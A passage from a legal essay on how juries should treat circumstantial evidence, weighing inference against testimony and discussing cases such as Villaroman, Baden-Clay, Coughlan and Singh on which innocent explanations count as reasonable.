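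Still, Krall's drafts lend some support to the premise about confusion. The first draft listed the exclusion of innocent hypotheses separately, after proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a juror could reasonably have thought it was an additional requirement. The second was stricter than anything Alderson said, because two clues can contradict each other even when each is consistent with guilt. These are drafting faults, and the Queensland Courts avoid them by telling jurors that the duty to acquit follows from the ordinary standard.

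The examples judges use to explain circumstantial evidence also matter. One is fresh snow on ground that was bare the night before. Overnight snowfall is the only serious explanation, so the example shows jurors that circumstantial evidence can be conclusive but gives them no practice in noticing when it isn't. The Judicial Commission of NSW suggests a different example, in which you wake to find the ground wet and infer that it rained overnight. The judge then points out that somebody may have used a hose or sprinkler, or that a pipe may have leaked.

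## Whether inference deserves more suspicion than testimony

A direction that applies only to circumstantial evidence needs a reason for treating that evidence differently, and the usual one is that inference can fail in a way that testimony can't. Classical Jewish law took this suspicion furthest. *The Cognitive Psychology of Circumstantial Evidence* (Heller, 2006) explains that it allowed a criminal conviction only on the word of two witnesses who had seen the accused commit the crime. The Talmud has judges warn witnesses that if they saw one man chase another into a ruin, followed, and found him holding a bloody sword while the victim writhed, they "saw nothing". The medieval scholar Maimonides defended the rule on the ground that a court that punishes on strong presumptions may one day execute an innocent person, which he considered worse than acquitting a thousand guilty people. Coke,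 by contrast, would treat a bloody sword as full proof if no other man had been in the house.

### Two chances to go wrong

The modern case for suspicion, as Berger puts it, is that circumstantial evidence gives the jury a second way to go wrong. The jury must decide whether to believe the witness, as it does with direct evidence, but it must also decide what the facts mean, and it can err in either decision.

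The bystander who picks up the smoking gun illustrates the second mistake. Suppose the witness who saw him running is honest, stood close by and is right about the man, the gun and the smoke. Cross-examination will reveal no error in the testimony, but the jury can still convict an innocent man. To avoid that, jurors have to ask about things the witness never saw, such as whether somebody else had time to fire the gun, drop it and leave.

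Suppose a witness sees a stranger shoot the victim under a street lamp, has a few seconds to look at him, and picks out the accused at an identity parade three weeks later. This is direct evidence, so on Berger's count the jury has one thing to decide. But to believe the witness, jurors have to infer that she saw the gunman's face well enough, that her memory of it lasted, that she recognised the accused and didn't just choose the man in the parade who looked most like the gunman, and that she is telling the truth. Berger acknowledges most of this in a footnote, which lists misperception, faulty memory, failures of communication and fabrication as sources of error in testimony. He counts them as one point of error, but could as easily have counted four.

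Greenstein (2009), in *Determining Facts*, argues that witnesses also draw inferences. His friend Alice walked into a room at her in-laws' house, saw a man standing with his back to her, took him for her husband and put her arms round him. He was her husband's brother. If someone had asked her a moment earlier, she would have said that she saw her husband, and a court would have called that direct evidence. Greenstein adds that she could have made the same mistake face to face if the brothers had been identical twins.

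He goes too far when he concludes that direct evidence is a myth, and that an eyewitness to a rape and an analyst who finds the victim's blood on a torn shirt from the defendant's home stand in exactly the same logical relation to guilt. If everything the eyewitness says is true, the defendant committed the rape, whereas the analyst's testimony could all be true and still leave open how the blood got onto the shirt. But a jury can't use this difference to decide which witness is more likely to be right.

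Likelihood ratios make the difference more exact. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, used them to measure the strength of evidence. The ratio here is the probability of the evidence if the defendant is guilty divided by its probability if the defendant is innocent. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence favours neither side. The following figures are invented to illustrate their method.

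Circumstantial evidence can be stronger than direct evidence, even though it requires a further inference to guilt. Suppose that the accused would certainly have been in the lane where the murder happened if he was guilty, and would have had a one in ten chance of being there if he was innocent. A neighbour who knows him well says he was there. She would say so 99 times in 100 if he was there, and once in 100 if he wasn't. The probability of her testimony is therefore 0.99 if he is guilty and 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.108, if he is innocent, which makes it about 9 times as likely if he is guilty. A second witness, who glimpsed the killing, names him as the killer. If such a witness would name him 60 times in 100 when he was the killer and 20 times in 100 when somebody else was, this testimony is only 3 times as likely if he is guilty. By this measure, the neighbour's circumstantial evidence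 is about three times as strong as the second witness's direct evidence.

However, even a perfect witness could not raise the first ratio above 10, because an innocent man might have been in the lane anyway. A perfect witness to the killing is not limited in this way. Berger is therefore right to the extent that the inference limits what a single circumstance can prove, however reliable its source. Several circumstances together can far exceed the limit of any one of them, provided they are independent. Schum and Martin also found that, under similar assumptions of independence, a weak link weakens the proof equally wherever it falls in the chain, whether it is doubtful eyesight at the start or a doubtful inference at the end.

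A witness's inferences may be more dangerous than a juror's, because they are harder to see. Jurors who reason from a smoking gun know that they are reasoning, and defence counsel can offer them another explanation. A witness who says "that is the man" has already drawn a conclusion, perhaps without noticing, and the jury hears it as something she saw. Studies with staged crimes show that mock jurors cannot tell accurate eyewitnesses from inaccurate ones, according to The Jury Expert, a publication for trial consultants.

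### *United States v. Nelson*

American judges have answered the suspicion of inference with cases in which the circumstances prove more than a witness could. Judge Browning gave a good example in *United States v. Nelson* (1969). Frank Brewton handed a bank teller a written demand and ran out with $627. Someone was waiting in a car in the next parking lot, racing the engine. Brewton got in on the passenger side and the car sped away. Some blocks off, a police officer saw the car with two men in it and gave chase. The car slowed, Roy Nelson jumped out on the driver's side and ran, and the car crashed into a tree with Brewton still inside. Nelson had $125 on him when the police caught him, and Brewton had tried to hide $502, which together make exactly $627. At most fifteen minutes had passed since the robbery.

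No witness identified Nelson as the man in the parking lot. Browning thought the circumstances proved to a moral certainty that he was, and that a courtroom identification by someone who had caught a "fleeting glimpse" of the driver would have been weaker proof. This is hard to dispute, because if Nelson was innocent, another driver must have handed him the car within a few minutes, and he must have had some other reason to carry part of the money and run from the police.

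Even so, Browning accepted the distinction Berger relies on. He wrote that direct evidence may fail because the witness loses credibility, and that circumstantial evidence may fail for that reason or because the inference is too speculative or remote. He denied only that this makes circumstantial evidence weaker in general.

His comparison also covers only the driver's identity. Nelson had a better argument about what he knew. Brewton might have planned some other crime, or meant to rob one of the shops and offices nearby, and Nelson might not have known that he had chosen the bank. The racing engine, the share of the money and the high-speed escape fit a driver who knew the plan, but they also fit one who expected a different crime and learned of the robbery when Brewton got in. Browning assumed for the sake of argument that the prosecution had to prove Nelson knew Brewton would rob the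 bank, and held that the jurors could reasonably find that he did. The circumstantial evidence proved that Nelson was the driver about as well as any evidence could, but it was much weaker on what he knew and left that open to serious question.

According to Greenstein, by 2009 the federal courts and about half of the states that had considered the matter held that circumstantial evidence is not inherently weaker than direct evidence. Ohio's courts agreed, but judges giving the state's standard instruction told jurors that the law permits circumstantial evidence because it is "not always possible" to establish the truth by direct evidence. A juror could easily take this to mean that circumstantial evidence is second best.

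### Mistaken convictions

Error rates seem at first to show that testimony deserves more suspicion than inference. Heller cites studies in which more than 58% of eyewitness identifications were wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of DNA matches. He also cites a well-known study by Hugo Bedau and Michael Radelet, which found that 68% of false convictions resulted from problems with direct evidence and 9% from problems with circumstantial evidence. Heller argues that if Maimonides was right about the harm of convicting the innocent, there is a stronger case for excluding direct evidence than circumstantial evidence.

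The comparison with DNA is unfair to testimony because it sets the best circumstantial evidence against a notoriously weak kind of direct evidence, and few circumstantial cases are as strong as a DNA match. It also measures only the first of Berger's two steps. Even when a laboratory correctly finds a man's DNA on a glass, the jury can be wrong about how it got there. Bedau and Radelet's percentages don't show which kind of evidence is more reliable. If most convictions rest on direct evidence, most false convictions will too, even if the two kinds are equally reliable. Comparing them would also require knowing how many correct convictions each had produced.

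The same caution applies to newer figures. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 147 people cleared in the United States in 2024. Mistaken identification contributed to 38 of the convictions (26%), false confessions to 22 (15%), and perjury or false accusation to 106 (72%). False or misleading forensic evidence contributed to 42 (29%). The percentages add up to more than 100 because many cases had more than one cause. *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor* (Levy, 2026) quotes the Registry's figures for 2025, which show forensic errors in 39 of 97 exonerations (40%).

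In 2013 The Jury Expert reported eyewitness error in 72% of 302 exonerations based on DNA. The much lower share in 2024 comes from the Registry, which includes exonerations of every kind. DNA tends to clear people convicted of crimes such as rape, where the attacker leaves a sample and the victim may have to identify a stranger, so the lower share doesn't show that witnesses have improved.

Lies now account for more of the known wrongful convictions than mistaken eyewitnesses do. No eyewitness or physical evidence supported Gilbert Merritt's murder conviction in Virginia. According to the Registry, an acquaintance testified that Merritt had confessed, and later said that a detective had coerced this testimony. The testimony was direct evidence, so the jury had to decide only whether to believe it.

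Circumstances can mislead just as badly. People can arrange them, although the eighteenth-century philosopher William Paley, whom Heller quotes, held that "circumstances cannot lie". The Registry records more than 200 exonerations of people convicted of possessing drugs and weapons that the Chicago police sergeant Ronald Watts and his fellow officers had planted. Subramanyam Vedam spent more than forty years in prison for murder in Pennsylvania before his lawyers uncovered mistakes in an expert's analysis of the victim's bullet wounds, along with evidence that undermined a key witness.

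Forensic mistakes of this kind are hard to place in Berger's classification. The expert's finding supports a circumstantial inference, but the error lies in the finding itself, so it belongs to the first step. Jurors who heard Alderson's direction would catch the error only if they considered a mistaken expert among the other explanations. The exoneration figures therefore give good reason to doubt identifications, informants and some experts, but they don't show whether inference in general is safer or more dangerous than testimony.

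### How people weigh conflicting evidence

Alderson also warned that people bend facts to fit a theory, and Berger thinks Schum and Martin proved him "entirely correct". Their experiment supports Alderson, but on a narrower point than Berger suggests.

The researchers recruited twenty students at Rice University, ten men and ten women, none of whom had taken a college course in probability. Over five and a half weeks, the students read written testimony in twelve invented felony cases. They estimated likelihood ratios in three ways and were never asked for a verdict. First they gave one figure for all the evidence in a case. Then they gave a figure for each main witness. Finally they answered detailed questions about every step, such as how likely the witness would be to say something if it was true and if it was false, and the researchers combined the answers mathematically.

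Twenty students each judged six contradictions between two witnesses who seemed equally credible. In 57 of these 120 judgments (48%), a student who was considering the testimony as a whole gave the second witness no weight or counted that witness's testimony as support for the first. Yet those same students' answers to the detailed questions counted the second witness against the first, as logic required.

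This is close to what Alderson described, though the students were weighing conflicting testimony and showed no bias towards guilt. They held on to whatever they had read first, and would presumably have done so if it had favoured the defence. At a real trial the prosecution normally presents its evidence first, so the same habit may work against the accused.

The students also counted repeated evidence twice, giving a second witness to the same event about as much weight as the first. They overvalued less obvious overlap too, such as testimony that the defendant was at the scene followed by testimony that his coat was found there. A juror who already believes the first witness learns little from the coat. In a circumstantial case, a long list of incriminating facts can therefore look overwhelming even when several of them prove the same thing.

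Other results point the opposite way. When the students judged a whole case at once and thought it favoured guilt, they typically rated the evidence only twice as probable if the defendant was guilty as if the defendant was innocent. That ratio was typically 5 when they judged witness by witness and 10 when they answered detailed questions. No one can say which figure was correct, and people may just dislike giving large numbers. Still, one would not expect people who rush to convict to give such a low figure for the whole case. The students also gave testimony less weight the more steps separated it from guilt, although no judge had told them to be careful.

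### Reluctance to convict on inference

Heller argues that real jurors make the opposite mistake to the one Alderson feared, undervaluing circumstantial evidence such as fingerprints and DNA and overvaluing identifications and confessions. In one study he relies on, jurors overestimated the accuracy of eyewitness identifications by more than 500%. In another, 66% of mock jurors misunderstood blood evidence in a way that led them to underestimate it significantly. A third study describes as surprising "how easily people can be persuaded to give no weight" to forensic evidence.

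These are studies of scientific evidence, which people may undervalue because they find the numbers difficult. They are less informative about conduct such as burying money after a murder. Heller himself thinks misunderstanding explains only part of the reluctance. In mock-jury experiments, people tended to acquit in circumstantial cases even when they knew the probability of guilt was high enough to convict, a result psychologists call the Wells Effect.

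Heller's explanation begins with the simulation heuristic, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can imagine it. Heller thinks that jurors try to imagine a scenario in which the defendant is innocent, and acquit if they succeed. An eyewitness gives them a vivid account of the defendant committing the crime, so it is hard to picture what else could have happened. When the evidence is a fingerprint, jurors have to imagine the scene themselves, and they can do so in more than one way. This habit would lead them to acquit too readily on good circumstantial evidence and to convict too readily on a bad identification.

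*12 Angry Men*, the 1957 film about a murder jury, can illustrate the first danger. One juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a boy accused of stabbing his father. Audiences usually see this as a triumph of reasonable doubt, but Vidmar, Beale and colleagues (2007) suggest in *Was He Guilty as Charged?* that the jurors may have freed a guilty man by neglecting the circumstantial evidence.

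But when Heller says that jurors "undervalue" circumstantial evidence, he assumes that they ought to convict once guilt is probable enough. Hodge's rule also requires them to exclude every reasonable innocent explanation, so a juror who acquits because one remains is doing what Alderson asked. On that view, the Wells Effect may partly reflect a sound understanding of the criminal standard. It would be a mistake only where the explanation jurors imagined was too far-fetched to deserve weight.

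Later experiments make this charitable reading harder to defend. In *Seeing is Believing*, Zamir, Ritov and Teichman (2014) found that people were less willing to impose liability on circumstantial evidence than on direct evidence. Their four experiments controlled for the usual explanations, which are that people think circumstantial evidence makes guilt less probable, that much of it is statistical, and that direct evidence rules out competing accounts more easily. They call the reluctance that remained an "anti-inference bias". This bias goes further than Hodge's rule, which gives jurors no reason to acquit once they have excluded the competing accounts.

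Seven further experiments in Zamir, Harlev and Ritov's *New Evidence About Circumstantial Evidence* (2016) help to explain the bias. It was much weaker when people were deciding whether to grant a benefit rather than impose liability. If they simply thought inference unreliable, they would have distrusted it in both situations. The bias did not grow with the severity of the penalty, so it isn't just fear of doing someone serious harm. Zamir and colleagues conclude that it reflects a largely conscious moral intuition that people should not be held legally liable on inference alone. Maimonides took a similar view. The bias also survived simple attempts to correct it, so it is doubtful that jurors lose it when a judge tells them, as Krall's judge did, that the law makes no distinction between the two kinds of evidence.

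### When each fear is justified

Both fears have some support, but they apply in different conditions. People who have begun to favour one side and must keep a lot of evidence in mind may overlook a contradiction or count the same fact twice, so Alderson was right to warn them. When a case visibly depends on inference, many people are already reluctant to find against the defendant. Telling them to exclude every other rational conclusion might make them acquit people they should convict.

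It is uncertain how large that effect would be. A proper test would give the same trial to two groups of mock jurors and read Alderson's direction to only one of them. Schum and Martin did not run such a test, since their students gave no verdicts. Zamir and colleagues tried to correct reluctance to rely on inference, whereas Alderson was trying to prevent haste in relying on it. Judges who call the direction a vital safeguard or a source of confusion are still guessing about its effect on verdicts.

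If Heller is right about how jurors think, the direction may be least necessary in the cases for which judges designed it. Jurors will often wonder unprompted how else a fingerprint could have got where it was found, but they are less likely to wonder whether a confident eyewitness picked the wrong man, so they have more need of someone to raise that question.

His theory also predicts hasty convictions in circumstantial cases where innocence is hard to imagine. Dr Peacock's case may have been one, since it is hard to picture an innocent doctor secretly burning a patient's body. How easily jurors think of an explanation depends on counsel's skill and their experience as well as on the evidence, so they may acquit because of a vivid story that is barely possible, or convict because the true one never occurred to them.

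## Which innocent explanations count as reasonable

How strict Hodge's rule is depends on which explanations the prosecution must exclude. Courts say that an explanation must be "reasonable" to count. Shaw recognised that no court could convict on inference if the prosecution had to exclude every conceivable explanation. But requiring the accused to prove an explanation before it counted would shift the burden of proof to the defence. Since 2016, the highest courts of Canada and Australia have had to decide what "reasonable" requires.

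### A laptop left for repair

Oswald Villaroman took his laptop to a repair shop because of trouble with its power button and battery. The technician opened some files at random to check that the software worked, found child pornography in the music folder and called the police. Villaroman admitted that the laptop was his and that the 36 files were child pornography. The prosecution still had to prove that he knew the files were there.

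The evidence of Villaroman's knowledge was circumstantial. In *R. v. Villaroman* (2016), the Supreme Court of Canada described a laptop with one user account, in his name, which somebody had used almost every day for more than two years. The files had come through LimeWire, a file-sharing program that downloads files only when the user searches and clicks on a result. Nearly all the file names suggested or described their contents. A user had changed the settings so that finished downloads went to the music folder, and had watched some of the videos. Some of the files had been on the laptop for about three months. Villaroman lived with two other people, and he accepted that neither had put the files there.

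But the laptop had no password, and the prosecution had no evidence of where Villaroman kept it. The trial judge convicted him. The Alberta Court of Appeal acquitted him because it thought the judge had wrongly refused to consider innocent explanations unsupported by evidence. It wondered whether the laptop was taken to work or college during the day, or kept where friends and colleagues could get to it. The Supreme Court held that the conviction was reasonable, set aside the acquittal, and sent the case back for a ruling on Villaroman's separate complaint about the police search.

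Justice Cromwell, writing for a unanimous court, agreed with Villaroman that innocent conclusions need not rest on inferences from proven facts. A 1965 Ontario decision had required them to. Cromwell rejected this requirement because it would oblige the accused to prove something, and because jurors must consider all the evidence when they decide whether they have a reasonable doubt.

A gap in the evidence can therefore support an innocent explanation, but the prosecution can't use it to support guilt. If nobody knows where the laptop was on a certain day, a juror may wonder whether somebody else had it, but may not assume that Villaroman had it in order to complete the case against him. Cromwell feared that jurors make such assumptions without noticing, which he called "filling in the blanks". His example was a wet road, much like the Judicial Commission of NSW's example of wet ground. Because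 of this risk, he agreed with Berger that a warning about inference has a separate purpose. He thought one would generally help jurors, although no particular wording has been compulsory since *Cooper*.

However, the prosecution doesn't have to disprove every conjecture. Cromwell held that an alternative explanation must come from logic and experience applied to the evidence, or to the lack of it. He preferred the word "reasonable" to Alderson's "rational", though he considered the two virtually synonymous and did not think it an error to say "rational". Jurors who hear about a "reasonable" doubt and then a "rational" conclusion might think these are different standards. Using "reasonable" for both removes a possible source of the confusion that Clark complained of in *Holland*.

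The result follows less clearly from these principles. If a gap in the evidence can support a doubt, a juror should be able to ask whether somebody else had used an unlocked, portable computer. Cromwell called this speculative because there was no evidence that anyone else had the opportunity, which sounds like the requirement he had just rejected.

A better justification is that Villaroman would still be guilty if somebody else had downloaded the files but he knew about them. For him to be innocent, somebody else had to have downloaded them and he had to have overlooked them for about three months, in his own music folder, on a computer in almost daily use. Cromwell hinted at this when he said that assuming Villaroman knew nothing was even more speculative. A judge could reasonably find this combination too unlikely to raise a doubt, even though another user is easy enough to imagine. Cromwell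 conceded that the prosecution's case was "not overwhelming" and that another judge might have decided it differently.

### A husband's denial

A month later, the High Court of Australia considered an innocent explanation that the accused had contradicted. Allison Baden-Clay disappeared from her home in Queensland on the night of 19 April 2012. Eleven days later her body was found under a bridge at Kholo Creek, about 13 kilometres away, too decomposed for the pathologist to determine how she died.

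In *The Queen v Baden-Clay*, French, Kiefel and colleagues (2016) set out the evidence that Gerard Baden-Clay had killed his wife. Leaves on her body came from six species of tree that grew at the couple's home, and four of those did not grow where the body lay. Blood matching her DNA profile was in the back of her car, which the couple had acquired only that February. He said the scratches on his cheek came from shaving, but three experts thought fingernails were the most likely cause. His phone was connected to the charger beside his bed at 1.48 a.m., when he claimed to be asleep.

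There was also evidence of a motive. He had restarted an affair with a former employee, Toni McHugh, and had promised her he would leave his marriage by 1 July. His wife believed the affair was over. Both women planned to attend the same conference the day after his wife disappeared.

Baden-Clay testified that he had gone to bed and knew nothing about his wife's death. His lawyers suggested that she might have drowned, fallen from a height, or died from the effects of alcohol or her medication. The jury convicted him of murder, which required an intention to kill her or do her grievous bodily harm.

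The Queensland Court of Appeal replaced the murder conviction with a verdict of manslaughter. It thought the jury could not reasonably exclude the possibility that the couple had fought, he had struck her without meaning serious harm, and she had died, perhaps by hitting her head as she fell. He might then have panicked, hidden the body and lied about the scratches. On this view, his lies and disposal of the body were consistent with manslaughter as well as murder.

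The High Court unanimously restored the murder conviction. It found no evidence of such a death, since the skull and the other bones were unbroken. The defence had also never put this explanation to the jury. When the trial judge raised a possible direction on unintentional killing, Baden-Clay's lawyer replied, "it's not our contention".

The most controversial part of the reasoning concerned Baden-Clay's own testimony. In *Weissensteiner v The Queen* (1993), where the accused had stayed silent, the High Court had said that an innocent hypothesis may cease to be reasonable if no evidence supports it and any such evidence would have to be within the accused's knowledge. The court thought the case against Baden-Clay was stronger because he had testified that he was not there when his wife died, which contradicted the hypothesis that he killed her by accident. It held that his testimony counted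 against that hypothesis even if the jury disbelieved him.

This reasoning can be criticised for penalising a false denial. The jury must have concluded that Baden-Clay was lying when he said he had nothing to do with the death, but that lie can't show how she died. A man who had killed his wife unintentionally and hidden her body might well deny everything, and so might a murderer. If both would be about equally likely to deny it, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the denial should make little difference to the choice between murder and manslaughter. The Queensland judges reasoned in much the same way. They accepted that the jury could reject everything he said as a lie, but thought that only the rejection of his account of the scratches advanced the prosecution's case.

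The criticism is sound but limited. A man on trial for murder has some reason to admit an accident if there was one, so his failure to do so is weak evidence against it, and very weak if he hopes to be acquitted altogether. The High Court's point about how the defence ran the trial is more persuasive. If his lawyers had argued that the death was unintended, the prosecution could have asked the pathologist about it and the jury could have considered the answer. It seems fair to hold an accused to such a tactical choice, but his lawyers' decision not to suggest an accident did not make one any less likely.

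The verdict is easier to defend on the rest of the evidence. The High Court thought jurors could find it too much of a coincidence that a man had accidentally killed his wife just when he wanted to be rid of her. They could also think that he had gone to greater lengths to conceal her death than someone would after an accident. And as there was no sign of a weapon, they could consider that it is hard to kill a person without one unless the killer is determined to do it.

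### The explosion on Bribie Island

*Coughlan v The Queen* (2020), decided by the High Court of Australia, concerned a holiday house in Queensland that exploded and burned down at about 6 pm one July evening in 2015. Its owner, Eamonn Coughlan, was close enough to suffer burns. He ran past several people who called out to him and rode off on a motorcycle he had parked round the corner. Three hours later he walked into a police station in distress and reported that someone had tried to kill him. A laboratory found petrol residues on his tracksuit trousers and shoes. A jury convicted him of arson and attempting to defraud his insurer.

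Coughlan did not testify, but the jury heard his police interviews. He said he had arranged to meet a man who wanted to buy the motorcycle, had forgotten the key to the house, had waited outside for an hour and was leaving when the house blew up. The High Court found parts of this implausible, though the police had confirmed what they could check, including that a friend had given him the motorcycle to sell.

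The prosecution argued that he had spread petrol inside the house and ignited the vapour. Two young men said they had smelled petrol outside shortly before the explosion. But one made his statement more than two years later, and the other gave inconsistent accounts of the conversation about the smell. The High Court also questioned whether anyone in the street could have smelled petrol inside the house. An open window might have let the smell out, but it would also have dispersed the vapour.

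The High Court held that the petrol on Coughlan's clothes, which seemed stronger evidence, could have come from an everyday activity. The Queensland Court of Appeal had ruled this out because Coughlan gave no evidence of such an activity. The laboratory's test could detect one part of petrol in a million, and the analyst could not tell how much there was or how old it was. She cited a study of people who had recently handled petrol. None of the 29 who had filled a car had traces on their clothes, but of the 17 who had filled a lawnmower, two had petrol on their shoes and one other had components of petrol on their clothing. Coughlan had used a petrol-powered leaf blower that morning, and the jury had to consider the possibility that he had spilled petrol, although he never said so.

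The two investigators agreed that a build-up of vapour had caused the explosion, but they could not identify the vapour or what had ignited it. They had examined the house only from outside and taken no samples, so there was no evidence of petrol in the remains. The evidence did not establish whether the house had a gas supply, and neither investigator could rule out an electrical fire. The High Court held that the prosecution had failed to exclude the possibility that an electrical fault had ignited a build-up of gas, and acquitted Coughlan.

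His lack of a financial motive further weakened the prosecution's case. He had just finished expensive renovations, had about $300,000 in the bank and was underinsured. Motive mattered more than usual because setting fire to his own house was a crime only if he meant to defraud the insurer. A detective had suggested that he burned it down in anger after an argument with his wife. That would have been strange, but it would not have been the arson the prosecution alleged. An explanation can therefore be a hypothesis of innocence even if the accused caused the fire, as long as it is inconsistent with guilt of the offence charged.

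### Reconciling the two Australian cases

Neither the accidental killing nor the gas explosion had direct support. In *Baden-Clay* the High Court objected that there were "no positive proved facts" from which to infer an accident, which is close to the Ontario test that Cromwell had rejected a month earlier. If the High Court had required such facts in every case, Coughlan would probably have lost, because nobody had proved a gas leak or a faulty wire.

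Much of the difference comes from what each accused would have known. If Baden-Clay killed his wife, he knew how she died, and an accidental killing contradicted his account of his own actions. Coughlan, if innocent, had no way of knowing why his house had exploded. He believed that somebody had tried to kill him. An electrical fault would make that belief wrong, but he could still be telling the truth about what he had done that afternoon.

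The petrol fits this distinction less well, since Coughlan was better placed than anyone to say how it got onto his clothes. But people can pick up a trace of petrol without noticing, so his failure to mention it shows very little, whereas a man would remember a fight in which his wife died. The principle from *Weissensteiner* is therefore sensible only for facts that an innocent person would know and remember.

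### Evidence that nobody looked for

The two cases also differ in what investigators checked. A pathologist examined Allison Baden-Clay's body and found no broken bones, which makes a fatal fall onto a hard surface less likely but doesn't rule one out. Nobody tested the remains of Coughlan's house for petrol, so the lack of petrol evidence is almost no indication of whether petrol was there. The lack of evidence still helped Coughlan, because the prosecution had to prove that petrol was there.

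Absence of evidence can count against an explanation when somebody has looked properly and would probably have found something if the explanation were true. When nobody has looked, the question remains open, which in a criminal trial normally favours the accused. Cromwell's rule about gaps applies most clearly in that situation. The police also have a good reason to investigate innocent explanations before trial, because a test that finds nothing may exclude an explanation that the prosecution would otherwise have to leave open.

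In *R. v. Singh* (2026), the Alberta Court of Appeal applied *Villaroman* to an investigation full of such gaps. According to *Convictions quashed, acquittal entered in reminder that convictions cannot rest on suspicion* (Hill, 2026), Jatinder Singh managed a window company whose production manager suspected him of pocketing customers' cash and deleting their orders. The production manager, who had no accounting training, searched the company's computer records himself and identified 23 suspicious transactions. During the trial, the prosecution conceded that it could not prove theft in 20 of them. In two of the remaining three, the orders were still in the records.

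The company also recorded cash payments in a paper logbook. The production manager never examined it and the prosecution never put it in evidence, but the trial judge reasoned that Singh could have left payments out of it. The judge also dismissed the lack of cash deposits in Singh's bank accounts matching the alleged thefts, because cash is hard to trace. The Court of Appeal treated this reasoning as filling gaps in the prosecution's case. The judge had also failed to consider properly whether another employee might have taken the money. One accounts employee had access to the drawer where the company kept cash overnight, but nobody interviewed her during the company's investigation or called her as a witness. The court acquitted Singh.

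Both Singh and Villaroman relied on the possibility that somebody else was responsible. Villaroman's alternative was an unidentified person who might have had access to the laptop, while Singh's was a known colleague with access to the money and the accounts. The court did not find that the colleague had stolen anything, and Singh did not have to show that she had. The alternative was more than a guess because her access was a fact in the case.

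*Alberta Court of Appeal delivers lesson in legal history* (Hill, 2026) describes *R. v. Beausoleil* (2025), in which the same court rejected the alternatives. A stranger had raped a woman in an Edmonton car park in 1981. More than thirty years later, a laboratory matched DNA from her dress to John Beausoleil, with odds of about one in 21 quintillion that a random person would match. The defence pointed to a discrepancy over the colour of the dress and to the risk of contamination, as a detective had stored some exhibits in his desk. But an expert testified that the only reasonable scientific explanation was that the male DNA came from sperm. Careless storage might explain a stray trace on the cloth, but it is much harder to see how it could have put Beausoleil's semen there. Jurors should consider poor handling of evidence, but it supports a doubt only if it could have produced the result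 that the prosecution relies on.

### Who has to raise the alternative

The accused need not suggest any innocent explanation. In *Baden-Clay*, French and colleagues repeated an earlier ruling that the defence doesn't have to establish an innocent inference or prove facts that support one. But a jury is unlikely to think of an explanation that nobody mentions, and judges differ about how far to go in looking for one. In June 2026 the Supreme Court of Virginia reversed a lower appeal court partly because that court had "developed its own hypothesis of innocence" (Mann, 2026, *Commonwealth of Virginia v. Alsharrief Malik Mahoney*). Minnesota's courts expect a defendant who challenges a verdict to point to evidence for the alternative.

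*Coughlan* shows the danger of relying entirely on the accused to raise the right alternative explanation. Coughlan represented himself at trial and spent much of his cross-examination trying to show that the police were biased against him. The detective in charge did admit that he hated him. The first appeal mainly concerned whether a second man had run from the scene. The High Court thought this had distracted attention from whether anybody had started the fire deliberately. If it had considered only the second man, Coughlan might well have remained convicted. A strict duty to raise the right alternative would be hardest on people without a good lawyer.

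Canadian judges apply a separate test when deciding which theories to explain to a jury. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2025) on *R. v. B.F.* explains that a judge must instruct the jury on an alternative theory only if it has an "air of reality", meaning that at least basic evidence supports it. B.F. was charged with attempting to murder her mother with insulin. The majority found no air of reality in the theory that she had only helped her mother inject herself in order to die. Canadian Lawyer's *SCC* reports that the mother denied injecting herself and that no witness said she had wanted to end her life. But according to Law360 Canada's *Supreme Court rules in R. v. B.F. attempted murder case*, two dissenting judges thought the evidence permitted a reasonable inference that the mother had chosen to end her life.

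The air of reality test applies to defences and lesser offences that need their own legal explanation. It does not replace *Villaroman*. The judge must still instruct the jury on every element of the offence, and a juror may still have a reasonable doubt because of a gap in the evidence. But jurors might wrongly take the judge's silence about a theory to mean that they are not allowed to consider it.

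### An empty safe

Courts decide whether an explanation is reasonable by asking how well it fits all the evidence, whether ordinary experience supports it, whether it is consistent with the defence's case, and whether anyone raised it at trial.

Suppose £4,000 disappears from the safe at a garden centre between Saturday evening and Monday morning. Two employees, Ruth and Colin, have keys to the building and know the code. Ruth locked up on Saturday, and on Sunday she paid off a £3,500 debt in cash. She testifies that she counted the takings, put them in the safe and went home, and that she paid the debt from savings she kept in a drawer. There is no sign of a break-in, and the police never asked Colin where he was that weekend. Ruth's lawyer suggests three ways she could be innocent.

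The first explanation is that a stranger learned the code with a hidden camera, copied a key and left no trace. This is possible and consistent with all the evidence, but it would fit almost any theft from a safe, and nothing about this one suggests it. A court would call it speculation, even though nobody can disprove it. It would become reasonable if the police found a camera above the safe.

The lawyer also suggests that the money never went into the safe, perhaps because somebody had already taken it to the bank. Businesses do make such mistakes, so ordinary experience supports this explanation better than it supports the hidden camera. But Ruth herself testified that she put the money in the safe, and under *Baden-Clay* that testimony would count heavily against the explanation. The reasoning is more convincing here than it was in *Baden-Clay* itself. Baden-Clay had a strong reason to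 deny killing his wife, whether or not he had meant to kill her, while Ruth had nothing obvious to gain by saying that the money was in the safe, so she was probably telling the truth.

The remaining possibility is that Colin took the money. He had the code and a key, and the failure to question him is a gap like those in *Singh*. But his guilt would explain only the empty safe. The jury would also have to accept that Ruth had £3,500 in a drawer and happened to pay her debt on the same weekend. This defence would be strong if bank statements showed that she had withdrawn a few hundred pounds every month, and weak if they showed that she had been penniless for a year.

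If there are no bank statements, reasonable jurors could disagree. Some would think that people often keep cash at home and that the police should have questioned Colin. Others would think the coincidence too great. The tests set out what both groups should consider, but they don't determine how much coincidence a reasonable explanation can contain.

Cromwell found two statements helpful in drawing the line between reasonable and unreasonable explanations. The 1936 Australian judgment *Martin v Osborne* required guilt to be so probable that "the contrary cannot reasonably be supposed". A 2014 Alberta decision said that alternatives must be reasonable, not just possible. Both statements use the word they are supposed to explain. Cromwell thought nobody could describe the line more clearly, and he left it to whoever decides the facts in each case. Philosophers face a similar problem when they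 ask which alternatives a person must rule out to know something.

Some disagreements about what is reasonable arise because someone has overlooked evidence, and argument can settle those. Three senior Queensland judges thought an accidental killing was a reasonable explanation of Allison Baden-Clay's death, and five High Court judges did not. The High Court faulted them partly for failing to weigh her husband's promises to McHugh and the risk that the two women would meet the next day. But Ruth's jurors could consider every piece of evidence in her case and still disagree about whether Colin's guilt was a reasonable possibility.

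## Whether each fact or only the whole must exclude innocence

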